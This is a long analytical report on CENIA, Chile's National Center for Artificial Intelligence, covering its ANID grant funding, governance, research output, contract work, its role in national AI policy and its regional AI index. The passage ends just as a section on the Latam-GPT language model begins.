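# CENIA, Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence, and its ties to the Ministry of Science

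## CENIA's founding, legal form and public funding

The National Center for Artificial Intelligence (Centro Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial, CENIA) is a non-profit research corporation in Santiago, Chile. It researches artificial intelligence, builds AI systems for companies and public bodies, and runs courses and public events. The Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, the Universidad de Chile, the Universidad Técnica Federico Santa María and the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez sponsor it. More than 150 professionals worked with the center in late 2024, according to *Centro Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial, CENIA* (2024), a fact sheet from ANID, the state agency that funds it. Álvaro Soto is the director and Marcela Peña is his deputy. Rodrigo Durán, the general manager, previously headed the center's outreach.

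CENIA grew out of a grant application that a group of academics made in 2021, with pledges of support from 12 companies. It is not a government office, despite the word "national" in its name. Its tie to Chile's Ministry of Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation (MinCiencia) is indirect and comes through the grant.

### How public money reaches the center

Congress votes the state budget each year, including the money for science. MinCiencia's handover report, *Traspaso de Gobierno 2022-2026*, describes the ministry as the main state body responsible for funding the national science and technology system. The ministry leaves the awarding of grants to the Agencia Nacional de Investigación y Desarrollo (ANID), a decentralized public service. ANID's *Concurso de Apoyo a Centros de Excelencia 2021* (2021) states that the agency runs programs to promote research "according to the policies"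 that the ministry defines. The arrangement has not changed since. ANID's *Concurso Nacional de Centros de Investigación y Desarrollo de Excelencia* (2024) cites that year's budget law among its legal grounds and the ministry's policies as its guide.

The ministry wrote a National Plan of Centers of Excellence for research centers, and ANID then called a contest under that plan. The comptroller's office, which checks the legality of state acts, reviewed the rules before the contest opened. Those rules, ANID's *Cuarto Concurso Nacional de Financiamiento Basal* (2021), bear a regional comptroller's stamp dated 21 December 2020.

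ANID's *Bases del Cuarto Concurso Nacional de Financiamiento Basal* (2021) defines the basal funding that winners receive as a core grant covering a large part of a center's recurrent operating costs over a long period, so that the center can keep operating and attract other money. The grant may not exceed 50% of the center's total estimated budget. The center must raise the rest, and at least 20% of the total budget must be cash from companies, other private or international sources, or regional governments.

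An international panel judges the science, which counts for 70% of the mark, and a national panel judges the finances and economic value, which count for 30%. The panels score each criterion from 0 to 5, and a score below 3 on any criterion eliminates the proposal. ANID appoints both panels, and the minister has no vote under the rules.

ANID's list of results that a center may promise and report includes taking part in advisory councils and committees that shape public policy. A center such as CENIA can therefore count advice to the ministry as a result of its grant, which gives it a reason of its own to seek such work.

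### Grant FB210017

ANID's *Chilean National Center for Artificial Intelligence Research (CENIA)* (2021) lists the award as basal grant FB210017, dated 2021–2025. The grant type, the year and the use of a temporary host university all suggest that it came from the fourth basal contest. The entry doesn't give the exact date of the award, but CENIA expected its first program year to end in November 2022, which implies that work began around November 2021.

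The applicants asked for US$11.20 million and received US$10.10 million, according to CENIA's *Memoria Año 2022 Gestión de Investigación, Administrativa y Asuntos Económicos* (2023). At the exchange rate the center used, 710.64 pesos to the dollar, the award comes to about 7,174 million pesos. This must cover the first five years rather than ten, because ANID's rules require at least 1,200 million pesos a year. The award averages 1,435 million pesos a year over five years, but would average only 717 million over ten.

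CENIA also reported the award as US$7.59 million, using the later rate of 945.47 pesos to the dollar. The peso amount was the same, so the grant had lost a quarter of its dollar value before the center's first server reached Chile. For a center that buys its computing hardware abroad, this loss was larger than ANID's original cut.

ANID also reallocated the funding. It reduced incentive payments to principal and associate researchers, arguing that most had stable university contracts and other small grants, and reduced travel because of the pandemic. It increased the amount for highly qualified professionals, intending it for a team of software engineers to work on company projects. CENIA reported that its scientific output had not suffered, but that it could not take on as many thesis students as it wanted.

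ANID also has to approve any change in the core team of researchers in advance, and it caps the salaries that a center may charge to the grant. Each year it checks whether the center has found the co-financing it promised, and it may suspend payments if the center has not. Even refitting offices needed formal authorization, which took several months.

During the first year, the money went to the Universidad Católica as temporary host. ANID's rules allowed this for groups without legal personality and gave them 18 months to acquire it. The arrangement was awkward because hiring and spending followed the university's procedures, and the university offered only temporary contracts, which put off candidates with permanent jobs. Three professionals handled the administrative set-up at first, and by July 2022 the executive team had ten people.

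The new corporation entered the civil registry on 8 February 2022, according to Registro Civil's *Certificado de Directorio de Persona Jurídica sin Fines de Lucro* (2026). But in mid-2022 CENIA still operated inside the university and complained that the rules for leaving were unclear, since the process was new to ANID as well. CENIA's *Memoria Año 2023 Gestión de Investigación, Administración y Asuntos Económicos* (2024) places the move to an independent corporation in CENIA's second year of work.

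### The board and the meaning of "independent"

CENIA's *Memoria Año 2024* (2025) describes a board of seven members. Four represent the founding universities, one represents Chilean industry, one represents the principal investigators, and the seventh is the director. Neither MinCiencia nor ANID has a seat. The board answers to the Ministry of Justice and the tax authority.

It is less clear who appoints the board members. CENIA's description of the board names the group each member represents, but not how that group chooses them. ANID's rules reserve no seat for ANID and let each center decide how members are appointed, provided that legal representatives of the host institutions keep a place.

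The civil registry's certificate, issued in January 2026, lists eight people instead of seven. Five of them are CENIA researchers: Soto, Peña, Claudia López, Pedro Maldonado and Pablo Barceló. But the registry last received information on the board in February 2022, and two of the universities changed their representatives in 2023, so the certificate is better evidence of the founding board than of the present one.

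The board meets twice a year to review performance, strategy and the budget, while Soto and his managers run the center. At its May 2023 meeting, the board praised the management, asked for clarification of the budget, and set up three committees, on AI ethics, the review of accounts, and bonuses and incentives.

An international advisory committee also meets every December to give feedback. Its five members in 2024 were Ricardo Baeza-Yates (Northeastern University), Tania Bedrax-Weiss (Google), Jaime Moreno (IBM), Bárbara Poblete (Amazon) and René Vidal (University of Pennsylvania and Amazon). Poblete was a principal investigator at CENIA in 2022. Four of the five work for large US technology companies, so any outside influence on the center's strategy through this committee is more likely to be corporate than governmental.

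CENIA calls itself an independent corporation, while an OECD entry lists it as part of a ministry program. Both descriptions are defensible. CENIA says it differs from other Chilean research centers because it has a legal personality separate from its founding universities. "Independent" therefore mostly means independent of the universities, with the power to sign contracts and employ people directly. The OECD entry reflects CENIA's dependence on a grant program that follows ministry policy.

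CENIA's formal dependence is therefore financial. ANID receives financial reports every quarter, tracks the center's indicators and can stop the payments, while the ministry sets the policy that ANID carries out. Documents of this kind cannot show whether an official has ever used that position to influence the center's research or advice, or whether the center has softened its views with the next evaluation in mind. Establishing that would require correspondence, successive drafts or testimony from those involved.

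### How much CENIA earns outside the grant

The center presents outside income as a way to become financially independent. Its technology-transfer team, which does contract work for firms and public bodies, brought in 2% of income in the first year and more than 22% in the second, against a target of 20%. In the third year the team secured US$644,000. CENIA's 2024 annual report puts this sum at 27% of total income in its summary, but at more than 27% of the center's "basal income" a few pages later. The two statements cannot both be right, because basal income is only part of total income.

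| | If 27% of total income | If 27% of basal income |
|---|---|---|
| Basal income | at most US$1.74 million | US$2.39 million |
| Total income | US$2.39 million | at least US$3.03 million |
| Contract work as a share of the total | 27% | at most 21% |

The report's chapter on the use of investment funds covers only hardware, so it does not resolve the question. CENIA bought a server for US$184,365 and network equipment for about US$40,000, together less than a tenth of its income on either reading.

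The size of the grant is a better check. The average yearly payment of 1,435 million pesos is about US$1.5 million at 945 pesos to the dollar. Adding the US$644,000 from contract work and the roughly US$300,000 the outreach team earned that year gives about US$2.5 million, of which contract work makes up 26%. This is close to the first reading. The second is less likely because it would require basal income of more than 1.5 times the average payment. It is still possible, since the payments need not be equal and ANID also counts other long-term state grants as basal.

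On this estimate, the grant still supplied about 60% of CENIA's income in its third year. That need not breach the 50% ceiling, because ANID applies it to a budget that includes contributions in kind and gives centers five years to reach the full share of co-financing. It is less clear that CENIA met the requirement of 20% in outside cash. A share of 27% would be well above the requirement and 21% barely above it, but some of the US$644,000 came from public tenders, and payments from a national ministry are not on ANID's list of sources that count toward the 20%. Such payments also reduce the center's dependence on one agency but not on the state as a whole.

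### After the first five years

ANID's rules provide for ten years of basal funding in two five-year phases, with an international evaluation in between. A center may not enter another basal competition until its award has ended or it has reached its tenth year of funding. CENIA's normal next step is therefore a renewal rather than a new competition.

The end date of the first phase is unclear. ANID's entry gives 2025, but five years from November 2021 would run to November 2026, which fits CENIA's count of 2024 as its third year. In March 2025, the center still planned to use ANID money to increase its postdoctoral researchers from four to six in the following period. CENIA's *Call for Application*, a more recent job advertisement, asks for a doctorate by May 2026 and excludes anyone paid from "other sources" of ANID. This wording suggests, but does not prove, that ANID funds the post itself.

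No source shows whether ANID has since renewed the grant, extended it or replaced it with another award. CENIA also has income from contracts and outreach, and it receives project money, such as the funds that CAF, the region's development bank, provides for the language model Latam-GPT. Based on the 2024 figures, contracts and outreach together would cover well under half of the center's spending, and project money must usually be spent on a specific purpose.

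The renewal also coincides with a government proposal to cut the ministry's budget for 2027 by 7.4%, from 588,756 million pesos to 545,355 million. A congressional subcommittee rejected the cut in October 2026, but the final budget also has to pass the joint budget committee and both chambers.

A smaller budget for the ministry, or even for ANID, would not directly reduce CENIA's budget either. The average yearly payment to CENIA equals about 0.25% of the ministry's budget before the cut, and the proposed cut is about thirty times that payment. ANID could absorb a cut of this size without reducing CENIA's funding, and it could also decline to renew the center's grant in a year without cuts.

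## CENIA's research lines and work with industry

CENIA divides its research into five lines, and a separate transfer unit handles contract work. Its latest annual report appears to be the one from March 2025, which covers roughly August 2023 to July 2024.

### The five research lines

Felipe Bravo and Iván Sipirán lead the line on deep learning for vision and language, which trains neural networks on images, video and text. One of its papers, *Large Language Models are Biased to Overestimate Profoundness* (2023), compared how people and models such as GPT-4 judge the depth of short statements. These were everyday remarks, motivational statements, and "pseudo-profound" statements, which sound deep but make no sense. The models' ratings correlated with the human ones, but every model except Tk-instruct consistently overrated the pseudo-profound statements. CENIA suggests a possible cause is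 reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which a model learns from people's judgments of its answers. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result may not hold for current models.

Researchers in the same line tested an AI assistant in a software engineering course with 179 students and 16 projects. Students posted progress reports on Slack, and the assistant suggested improvements using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In a voluntary weekly survey, students reported whether the tool was easy to use and whether they preferred its suggestions. Elsewhere in the same report, CENIA credits an assistant by Andrés Neyem and Marcelo Mendoza with significantly improving learning. A survey like this can't establish that, because it records students' opinions of the tool rather than measuring their learning.

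Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn patterns from data, with explicit knowledge and rules of reasoning. CENIA hopes that such systems will need less data, cope better with unfamiliar problems and explain their decisions. Pablo Barceló and Cristóbal Rojas lead this line, and much of its work is mathematical. One December 2023 paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, is about the Weisfeiler-Leman test, a procedure for telling two graphs apart. The test labels each node, repeatedly updates each label based on the labels of neighboring nodes, and then compares the two graphs' sets of labels. Many neural networks for graphs work in a similar way, so they also can't distinguish graphs that the test can't.

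The paper applies a stronger version of the test, which labels groups of d − 1 points, to clouds of points in d-dimensional space (in three dimensions, the groups are pairs). Three rounds are enough to distinguish any two clouds unless one is a shifted, rotated or mirrored copy of the other.

Few of the line's papers in the 2024 report combine neural networks with rules. Most deal with the theory of learning or with search algorithms that weigh several goals at once. Jorge Baier and Carlos Hernández received a distinguished paper award for their search work at AAAI, a major AI conference, in 2022.

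The brain-inspired line, under Pedro Maldonado and Marcela Peña, brings together neuroscientists, psychologists and AI researchers. *Exploring Biological Challenges in Building a Thinking Machine* (2024) compares the small circuits of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, with current AI models and identifies differences in structure, learning and energy use. It makes a conceptual proposal for systems whose parts pursue local goals instead of one global objective. Other papers from the line are closer to neuroscience or psychology than to AI. One found that standard hearing thresholds are a poor guide to dementia risk in people with normal hearing or mild hearing loss, and another found that a short tablet program improved young children's language.

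Paula Aguirre and Carlos Sing-Long lead the line on machine learning constrained by the laws of physics. Its main tool is the physics-informed neural network, which in its usual form learns by reducing two errors at once:

total error = data error + λ × equation error

The data error is the gap between the network's predictions and the measurements. The equation error is how much the predictions violate a known physical law, such as the equation for heat flow, and λ sets how much that violation counts. The law constrains the predictions where measurements are scarce. *Δ-PINNs* (2024) extends the method to objects with complicated shapes, using techniques from reduced-order modeling, which describes a large system with few variables. CENIA calls the solutions more efficient and precise but gives no figures.

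This line also studies wildfires. For a May 2024 paper, researchers examined seven fires in central Chile, in areas where housing meets open land. They used field surveys, satellite and drone images, and mapping software to build a dataset of damaged and undamaged houses, with 16 variables covering the houses' physical features, their layout and the resources available to fight the fire. Valentín Barriere and Cristian Buc won a government competition with a separate project on detecting and predicting fires early. CENIA reports no accuracy figures for that project, and Barriere has since left for a post at the Universidad de Chile.

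Claudia López and Marcelo Mendoza head the human-centered line, which studies how AI affects people and develops tools for its fair and transparent use. Its researchers presented Botcheck, a method for finding Spanish-language accounts that imitate human users, in *Detection and Impact Estimation of Social Bots in the Chilean Twitter Network* (2024). In tests on a very large set of labeled accounts, Botcheck outperformed other leading methods. A team under Mendoza won two categories of DIPROMATS, a 2024 competition on detecting propaganda.

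None of the papers in the 2024 report is about AI safety in the sense of keeping highly capable systems under human control. The human-centered line lists "safe" AI among its aims, but its papers are about education, misinformation, public services and bots. The study of profoundness comes closest, because it bears on a side effect of a common alignment method. The "alignment" group in CENIA's language model project, Latam-GPT, builds data to adapt the model to the interests of different Latin American groups. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, has funded CENIA's regional AI index.

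### How much the center publishes

| Reporting year | Publications | Target | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 – July 2022 | 93, indexed or not | none stated | 2 |
| August 2022 – July 2023 | 65 indexed | 40 | 12, with industry and government |
| August 2023 – July 2024 | 94 indexed | 44 | 15, with industry |

The first figure is not comparable with the other two. It comes from a gender-balance survey that CENIA carried out in June 2022, about seven months after work began. A new center is unlikely to publish 93 papers in seven months and then 65 in a full year. The survey was not limited to publications indexed in recognized databases, and it probably included work that researchers had started at their universities.

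CENIA's targets were low. Its goal for the third year was 44 papers, although it had published 65 the year before, so publishing more than twice the target is weak evidence of success. The 45% increase over the previous year, which CENIA gives as 50%, is more informative. The target for doctoral students was just as easy. The original proposal promised at least 40 after five years, and CENIA already counted 37 by July 2022. Many of them had probably come with their supervisors, since the center was then paying for all or part of the thesis work of only 27 graduate students.

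CENIA's 2024 report is inconsistent about the quality of its publications. Its summary says that more than half of the 94 publications were at conferences rated A or A+, the top grades, but two later passages apply the same share to 53 conference participations. The summary's version implies at least 48 papers at top conferences, while the later passages imply at least 27 appearances. The lower figure is more likely because the later passages give the total used to calculate the share, though they don't give the number of papers among the 53 appearances.

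In the second year, CENIA presented 71% of its conference papers at top-rated events. The share may have fallen in the third year, but the two years' percentages may not be comparable. The average impact factor of its journal publications, which measures how often researchers cite a journal's articles, rose from 2.1 to 3.

ANID's fact sheet, *Centro Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial, CENIA*, lists "more than 137" publications in three years, while the center's reports give 159 for the second and third years alone. The fact sheet lists 12 transfer contracts, the same number that CENIA reported for its second year, so it may repeat older figures from the center. Counting the individual papers on CENIA's page in DataCiencia, ANID's public database, would be a better check than either total.

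CENIA may have a financial reason to count its publications generously. ANID's *Convenio de subsidio CTI250001* (2026), an agreement with another research center, makes every payment after the first depend on a satisfactory progress report, which must state the center's output of accepted publications. CENIA's own agreement may have different terms.

It is harder to tell how many of these papers exist because of CENIA, since most of its principal and associate researchers also work for universities and a paper can count for both institutions. In its first report, CENIA estimated that its researchers produced more than 90% of Chile's AI research, a share that mainly reflects whom the center recruited.

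CENIA has a small full-time research group of its own and has struggled to keep people. Barriere and two postdoctoral researchers left during the third year, and the center had difficulty finding strong replacements. It planned to increase its full-time researchers from three to five.

The center contributes mostly money, equipment and students to the rest of the research. In its first year it funded 28 of the 30 projects its researchers proposed. It later linked two servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 processors, so researchers could train large language models across both. The number of affiliated students rose from 84 in mid-2022 to 159 in the third year, when 37 of them finished theses. The universities would have done some of this without the center, but they probably would not have had the shared hardware.

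### The transfer unit and its clients

The transfer unit offers clients generative AI, optimization, staff training and help with strategy, according to CENIA's page *How to take artificial intelligence beyond the limits of the possible?*. On the same page, CENIA advertises its "fundamental role" in debates on AI and legislation, using its policy work to attract clients who may, in some cases, have an interest in the laws under debate.

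By mid-2022 the unit had 18 engineers but only two contracts, with the telecommunications company Entel and the retail technology company Zippedi. Companies took longer to sign than CENIA had expected. The center learned to look for a "champion" inside each company, and to choose projects based on access to data, business impact and whether AI could do the job. The number of projects grew sixfold in the second year. CENIA attributes this partly to its separation from the Universidad Católica, which left it freer to negotiate prices and intellectual property. Five of that year's 12 contracts came from companies that had supported the center since its founding.

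In the third year, CENIA reported 20 licenses and agreements, 15 contracts with industry and 21 projects with companies. Adding these numbers could count the same work twice, since one contract can lead to several projects. The 20 licenses and agreements may also include deals that bring in no sales, because the report elsewhere lists more than 20 cooperation agreements with universities, government bodies and development banks. The contracts are the best measure of demand. If all US$644,000 the unit secured that year came from the 15 contracts, the average was about US$43,000, the price of a small software project.

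Zippedi, one of CENIA's clients, is a spin-off of the Universidad Católica, and CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto, received a university entrepreneurship award for it. DICTUC, another client, is the technology-transfer arm of the same university's engineering school. Such contracts are common around universities and are no sign of wrongdoing, but they are weaker evidence of outside demand than contracts with unconnected companies.

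The 2024 report describes 15 projects. Seven are for companies, including the fuel company Copec and the bank BCI. Four are for government bodies:

- an assistant that answers citizens' questions for ChileAtiende, the state's information service;
- a platform that analyzes traffic cameras for the Undersecretariat of Transport;
- a system for the public prosecutor's office to sort cases in advance and help with precautionary measures;
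- a system for the Foreign Ministry that monitors the borders and warns of unusual geopolitical events.

MinCiencia is not among the clients, so the contract work gives CENIA ties to the state outside the ministry. The prosecutor's project carries the most obvious risk to individuals. CENIA describes it as a way to speed up prosecutions and mentions no test for errors or bias. The human-centered line would be well placed to run such a test because it published a study in May 2024 on how people experience and trust public services that use algorithms.

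### From problem to result

CENIA follows its project for KoAndina, a large drinks producer and distributor, further than any other. The company had to keep the right stock of each product at every distribution center. CENIA first automated data collection and storage, then built an optimization model that follows the company's business rules and produces ready-to-use supply plans. The second phase, under way at the time of the report, was to extend the system across Chile and then to countries such as Argentina and Paraguay.

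The move to a second phase suggests that KoAndina found the first one useful, but the report gives no figures for savings or shortages and does not compare the results with the company's earlier planning. In the DICTUC project, CENIA built a model to supplement human ratings of how acceptable products are. CENIA reports that the model needs "significantly" fewer raters with no loss of quality, but does not give the number of raters before or after.

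The translator for Mapudungun, the language of the Mapuche people, and Rapa Nui, the language of Easter Island, is better known but has fewer results to show. In 2022 CENIA was developing tools to translate between Spanish and each language. By the third year the project, led by Carlos Aspillaga, covered both text and speech and had funding from Chile and abroad. CENIA was also discussing versions for Nahuatl in Mexico and Guaraní in Paraguay. CENIA says the translator has had a concrete effect on cultural preservation, but it reports no accuracy scores, user numbers or assessments by native speakers. Accuracy matters especially here because these languages have few speakers who could catch a bad translation.

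In 2025 the state development agency CORFO awarded NOVA-IA, a technology program on food and AI, to a group led by DICTUC, Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile and CENIA, according to the university's *Cuenta Dirección de Transferencia UC 2025* (2026). CENIA was thus still winning applied work after its third year, again with partners from one of its founding universities.

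## CENIA's part in national AI policy

MinCiencia leads Chile's National AI Policy, which runs until 2031. CENIA as an institution did not contribute to the first version, which the ministry approved on 20 September 2021, about two months before the center began work. Some of the academics behind the center's grant application may have contributed as individuals, since the ministry consulted experts and the public in 2020 and 2021. MinCiencia's *Aprueba actualización de la "Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial"* (2025), the decree that updates the policy, lists the creation of CENIA among the steps that followed the first version.

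### The UNESCO assessment and the 2024 update

In 2023 the ministry applied UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), with support from CENIA. The RAM assesses how prepared a country is to use AI ethically, and is meant to find gaps within that country rather than to rank it against others. It combines figures with qualitative judgments on public institutions, governance, ethics, data, education and infrastructure. More than 300 people from government, universities, industry and civil society took part between June and September, in six meetings around the country and one online. The report came out in October.

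MinCiencia's handover report describes the gaps the ministry was trying to close: public bodies had no common guidelines for buying or using AI, the state had no baseline of its skills and infrastructure, and ministries coordinated poorly. The ministry concluded that the state's ability to regulate, supervise and use AI needed as much attention as the technology. The report says the RAM results directly guided the new action plan, which puts more weight on governance.

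CENIA's contribution is much less clear. The handover report describes a "strategic alliance" with the center that brought expert knowledge into the design of policy instruments and supported the RAM. It does not specify whether CENIA supplied staff, data or text. The decree attributes the RAM to UNESCO and does not mention CENIA in its account of the process. The ministry is more specific about GobLab, a laboratory at the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, which provided tools for assessing bias, documenting AI systems and analyzing the impact of algorithms.

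The outgoing government wrote the handover report about its own work and had an interest in presenting its policy as backed by experts. The report is still good evidence that CENIA took part in the process, because many people attended and could contradict a false claim. It is poor evidence that CENIA influenced the policy, because the ministry's description of the alliance doesn't include any CENIA proposal that the ministry adopted.

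According to MinCiencia's decree, the policy update included recommendations from a Committee of Experts on AI, which reviewed the document in 2023. The decree doesn't name the committee's members or separate their proposals, so it doesn't show how many of them belonged to CENIA. The ministry also drew on a report from a Senate working group and an online consultation with 640 participants in early 2024, so any advice from CENIA was one contribution among many.

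The updated policy dates from April 2024 and appeared in the official gazette in January 2025. In *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025*, Soto, Durán and colleagues (2026) count 70 goals under the policy's three main headings and list CENIA among the organizations that carry it out, along with the ministry, universities, companies, civil society and international bodies. The government still coordinates the policy. The ministry runs a network of AI contacts in 18 ministries and public services, and a council of ministers on AI met for the first time in 2025.

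The handover report also lists public training programs, such as Hazlo con IA ("Do it with AI"), among the ministry's work. Its summary of the alliance with CENIA names only one project, Latam-GPT, and does not mention these programs.

### The AI bill of 2024

The government filed an AI bill (Bulletin 16821-19) on 7 May 2024 and merged it with a bill that members of Congress had introduced in 2023. The Chamber of Deputies approved it in general by 63 votes to 47, probably on 4 August 2025, although the main text of the handover report puts the vote in May. The Chamber later sent the Senate a version with some provisions removed. The Senate committee had not begun discussing it when the government left office in March 2026.

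The bill sorts AI systems by risk, prohibits some uses and requires labels on artificially generated content. The Chamber's science committee counted 41 public hearings, 17 on the government's bill and 24 on the earlier one. MinCiencia reports these numbers but does not name the witnesses. CENIA's staff may well have testified, since the center advertises its role in debates on AI legislation, but the ministry's account does not show whether they did or what they asked for.

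While the bill was before Congress, CENIA leaders Álvaro Soto and Rodrigo Durán wrote in a foreword to the 2025 edition of the center's regional AI index that Latin America was slow to open up its data. They also complained that the region often gave priority to regulatory debates that could obstruct useful technology. They did not name Chile or its bill, but their emphasis differs from that of the ministry, which argued that protecting rights makes innovation easier by giving developers clear rules. The foreword is some evidence that CENIA does not simply repeat the ministry's position.

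### How the regional index works

CENIA has published the Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) every year since 2023. It prepared the third edition with ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, according to ECLAC's *ILIA 2025* (2025). Four people from CENIA and three ECLAC officials coordinated the accompanying country profiles and methodology, which the European Union paid for.

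The 2025 edition covers 19 countries and has more than 100 individual measures, grouped into three dimensions:

| Dimension | Weight | Chile, 2025 | Regional average | Chile's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling factors: infrastructure, data and skills | 40% | 65.18 | 43.81 | 1 |
| Research, development and adoption | 35% | 67.65 | 38.75 | 1 |
| Governance: strategy, international ties and regulation | 25% | 83.24 | 47.57 | 2 |
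| Total | 100% | 70.56 | 42.98 | 1 |

The authors first adjust many of the raw figures for population or another measure of a country's size. They then usually convert each figure to a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The index reverses the scale for measures where a lower value is better, such as the price of broadband. Each indicator is the simple average of its measures, and fixed weights combine the indicators into the three dimensions and the total score. Where a country has no data, the index uses an estimate based on related measures or the value from a country with a similar income per person.

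A score of 100 usually means the best result in the region, which may be modest by world standards. In the corrected 2024 figures, Chile scores 100 for "unicorns", private start-ups worth at least US$1 billion, because it had two and a small population.

The fourth edition, launched on 20 October 2026, partly addresses this problem. It adds Trinidad and Tobago to the ranking and compares the region with Germany, Spain, Estonia, Portugal and Singapore, according to TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026). Chile came first with 71.4 points, ahead of Brazil with 68.4 and Uruguay with 67. Colombia was fourth, more than ten points behind Uruguay.

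Corvalán (2026), in *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA*, reports that Chile trails the European and Asian countries it is compared with in infrastructure, research and adoption, and singles out adoption by companies. Brazil has 92% of the processing capacity of the region's 20 countries, and Germany has 29 times as much as Brazil. Across the region, 27.6% of large companies use AI, but only 6.8% of small ones do.

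### Can the ministry rely on the index?

MinCiencia cites Chile's first place in the index to support its policy. The 2024 update credits the index to "CENIA, 2023" and summarizes its findings on Chile in nine points. The handover report mentions the first place again in its chapter on the AI bill but does not name the index's producer there. This use of the ranking is open to an obvious objection, because the ministry's own agency, ANID, funds the center that produces it.

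The people who run the index also represent CENIA in public. Durán is executive director of ILIA and general manager of the center. Cooperativa's *Vanguardia chilena en IA bajo examen* (2026) introduces Antonia Moreno as the index's executive secretary and CENIA's head of public advocacy.

CENIA is also partly measuring its own work. Research makes up 14% of the total score, based on AI papers, active researchers, research centers and appearances at leading conferences. CENIA estimates that its researchers produce most of Chile's AI research. Another 12.5% of the score depends on a country's AI strategy, its public consultation and its institutions, which in Chile are largely the ministry's work. Chile therefore earns points when the ministry writes a policy, and the ministry then cites those points in support of the policy. Any serious index would have to count research and strategy, but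 the results would be more convincing if the index's author had no stake in either.

In the corrected scores for 2024, Chile led Brazil by 5.9 points overall, and 3.8 of those points came from its higher research score. With equal research scores, Chile would still have led by about two points, so its first place that year did not depend on CENIA's papers alone.

ECLAC's part in the index is a safeguard, since the commission answers to governments across the region and has no reason to favor Chile. An advisory committee of 70 people from 18 countries also helps to find data, and in August 2025 it had ten days to comment on a draft. But ECLAC itself describes CENIA as having the leading role. The UN published the country profiles and methodology without editorial review, with a notice that the opinions are the authors' alone.

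The published method is a better defense, because it lets outsiders look for mistakes. In the 2024 edition, Soto and colleagues admit several mistakes, which they blame on manual spreadsheet work. They had left conference appearances out of the research score, counted research again under innovation, and divided some countries' unicorn counts by the wrong population. The corrections cut Chile's total from 73.07 to 70.19 but widened its lead over Brazil from 3.8 points to 5.9, because Brazil lost more. Chile was the only country whose research score rose.

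At least one of the corrected tables still looks wrong. It gives Uruguay 52.84 points for unicorns although it lists none there, and gives Brazil 39.27 where the published formula would give about 79. It is unclear whether these scores went into the totals. If they did, the effect on Brazil was probably no more than half a point, too little to change the order. Some of the data on supercomputers, online courses and AI apps is also not public, so outsiders cannot check it.

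CENIA's index also reports Chile's weaknesses, which suggests that it does not exist to please the ministry. In 2025 Chile was below the regional average for graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models, and for spending on research and development. It ranked 12th for AI-related industry and 13th for software development. Only 18% of its AI authors were women, the third-lowest share in the region. The 2026 edition found that only Brazil and Colombia had budgets for their AI strategies, which is a criticism of Chile's policy.

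CENIA's discussion of the policy is gentler in places. The 2025 profile of Chile acknowledges that the strategy has no stated total budget, but adds that a mix of state and international money "ensures flexibility". The profile of Uruguay notes the same gap without that remark. This one small difference in wording does not show pressure from the ministry.

The ranking is reasonable evidence that Chile is ahead of its neighbors, but much weaker evidence that the ministry's policy put it there. Good internet connections and established universities also raise the score, and Chile had both before the policy. MinCiencia writes that it used the RAM partly because international and regional indicators could not show how ready the state was to adopt AI.

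### After the change of government in March 2026

Ximena Lincolao, science minister under the new government, spoke at the launch of the 2026 index. She acknowledged Chile's earlier efforts and said the government was studying how the country could enter the semiconductor industry. Her presence shows that the ministry and CENIA remained in contact, but a speech at a public event is little evidence that she takes the center's advice.

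CENIA's clearest intervention since then concerns copyright. The government proposed a broad exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material, which includes training AI models. The exception was Article 8 of its National Reconstruction bill. Durán, in *Un esquema que ofrezca certeza jurídica al minimizar el riesgo de judicialización*, a column of July 2026, argued for it on three grounds:

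- Less risk of lawsuits could attract investment in data centers, especially for training, to a country that already has abundant renewable energy and good connections.
- Models that train on little Chilean material make more mistakes about Chile.
- Later models learn increasingly from text that earlier models wrote, so a culture missing from the data now could disappear from them altogether.

He accepted that publishers and artists legitimately feared losing income, but compared them to the logician Kurt Gödel, who starved because he feared poison. He also found it curious that the government had put the measure in the bill's chapter on revenue.

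The argument about culture is the strongest of the three, but it supports access to Chilean texts without showing that access should be free, since developers could pay for licenses or sign agreements with publishers. CENIA responds in the 2026 index, which treats the lack of specific rules on data mining as an obstacle to training models locally. At the launch, speakers cited Latam-GPT, whose scale was limited because its developers relied on agreements to obtain data. CENIA leads that project and would benefit from the exception, but Durán's column does not mention this interest. He seems to support the government on this point more because CENIA develops models than out of deference to the ministry.

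The government also announced a new AI bill in August 2026. It is not clear whether CENIA had any part in the bill or in Lincolao's agreement with the US company OpenAI, reported in November. Lavín Mujica (2026), in *Cuando los fabricantes de la IA dan la alarma*, criticized her for opening the door to the industry while AI companies themselves were raising the alarm. The agreement also contrasts with the previous government's stated aim of reducing Chile's dependence on foreign technology, which had given CENIA a natural place in that government's policy.

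### CENIA's public view of AI risk

Durán often speaks for the center on the dangers of AI. In August 2026 he responded on television to Bill Gates's warnings about job losses and cyberattacks. 24 Horas' *Rodrigo Durán (Cenia) "No hay ningún tipo de trabajo u ocupación"* reports that he said generative AI could not fully speed up any occupation in Chile. He also warned that the United States and China dominate the technology's development.

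Durán was more explicit in September, when he said there is a "real risk" from AI in the wrong hands (Ferraro, 2026). He does not consider AI a "risk in itself" and thinks the threat comes from people who use it irresponsibly.

This view covers fraud, cyberattacks and careless use by companies or governments. It leaves out harm that no user intends, such as when a system pursues a goal its developers didn't mean to give it. Rules against misuse apply mainly to users, so regulating unintended behavior calls for testing a system before anyone uses it. Durán and Soto did call for rigorous evaluation of AI systems' safety and their "alignment with human objectives" in their foreword to the 2025 index.

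## Latam-GPT, the language model built with the ministry

Latam-GPT is a large language model, a system trained to write by predicting the next piece of text. Its developers want it to contain more information about Latin America than foreign models do.

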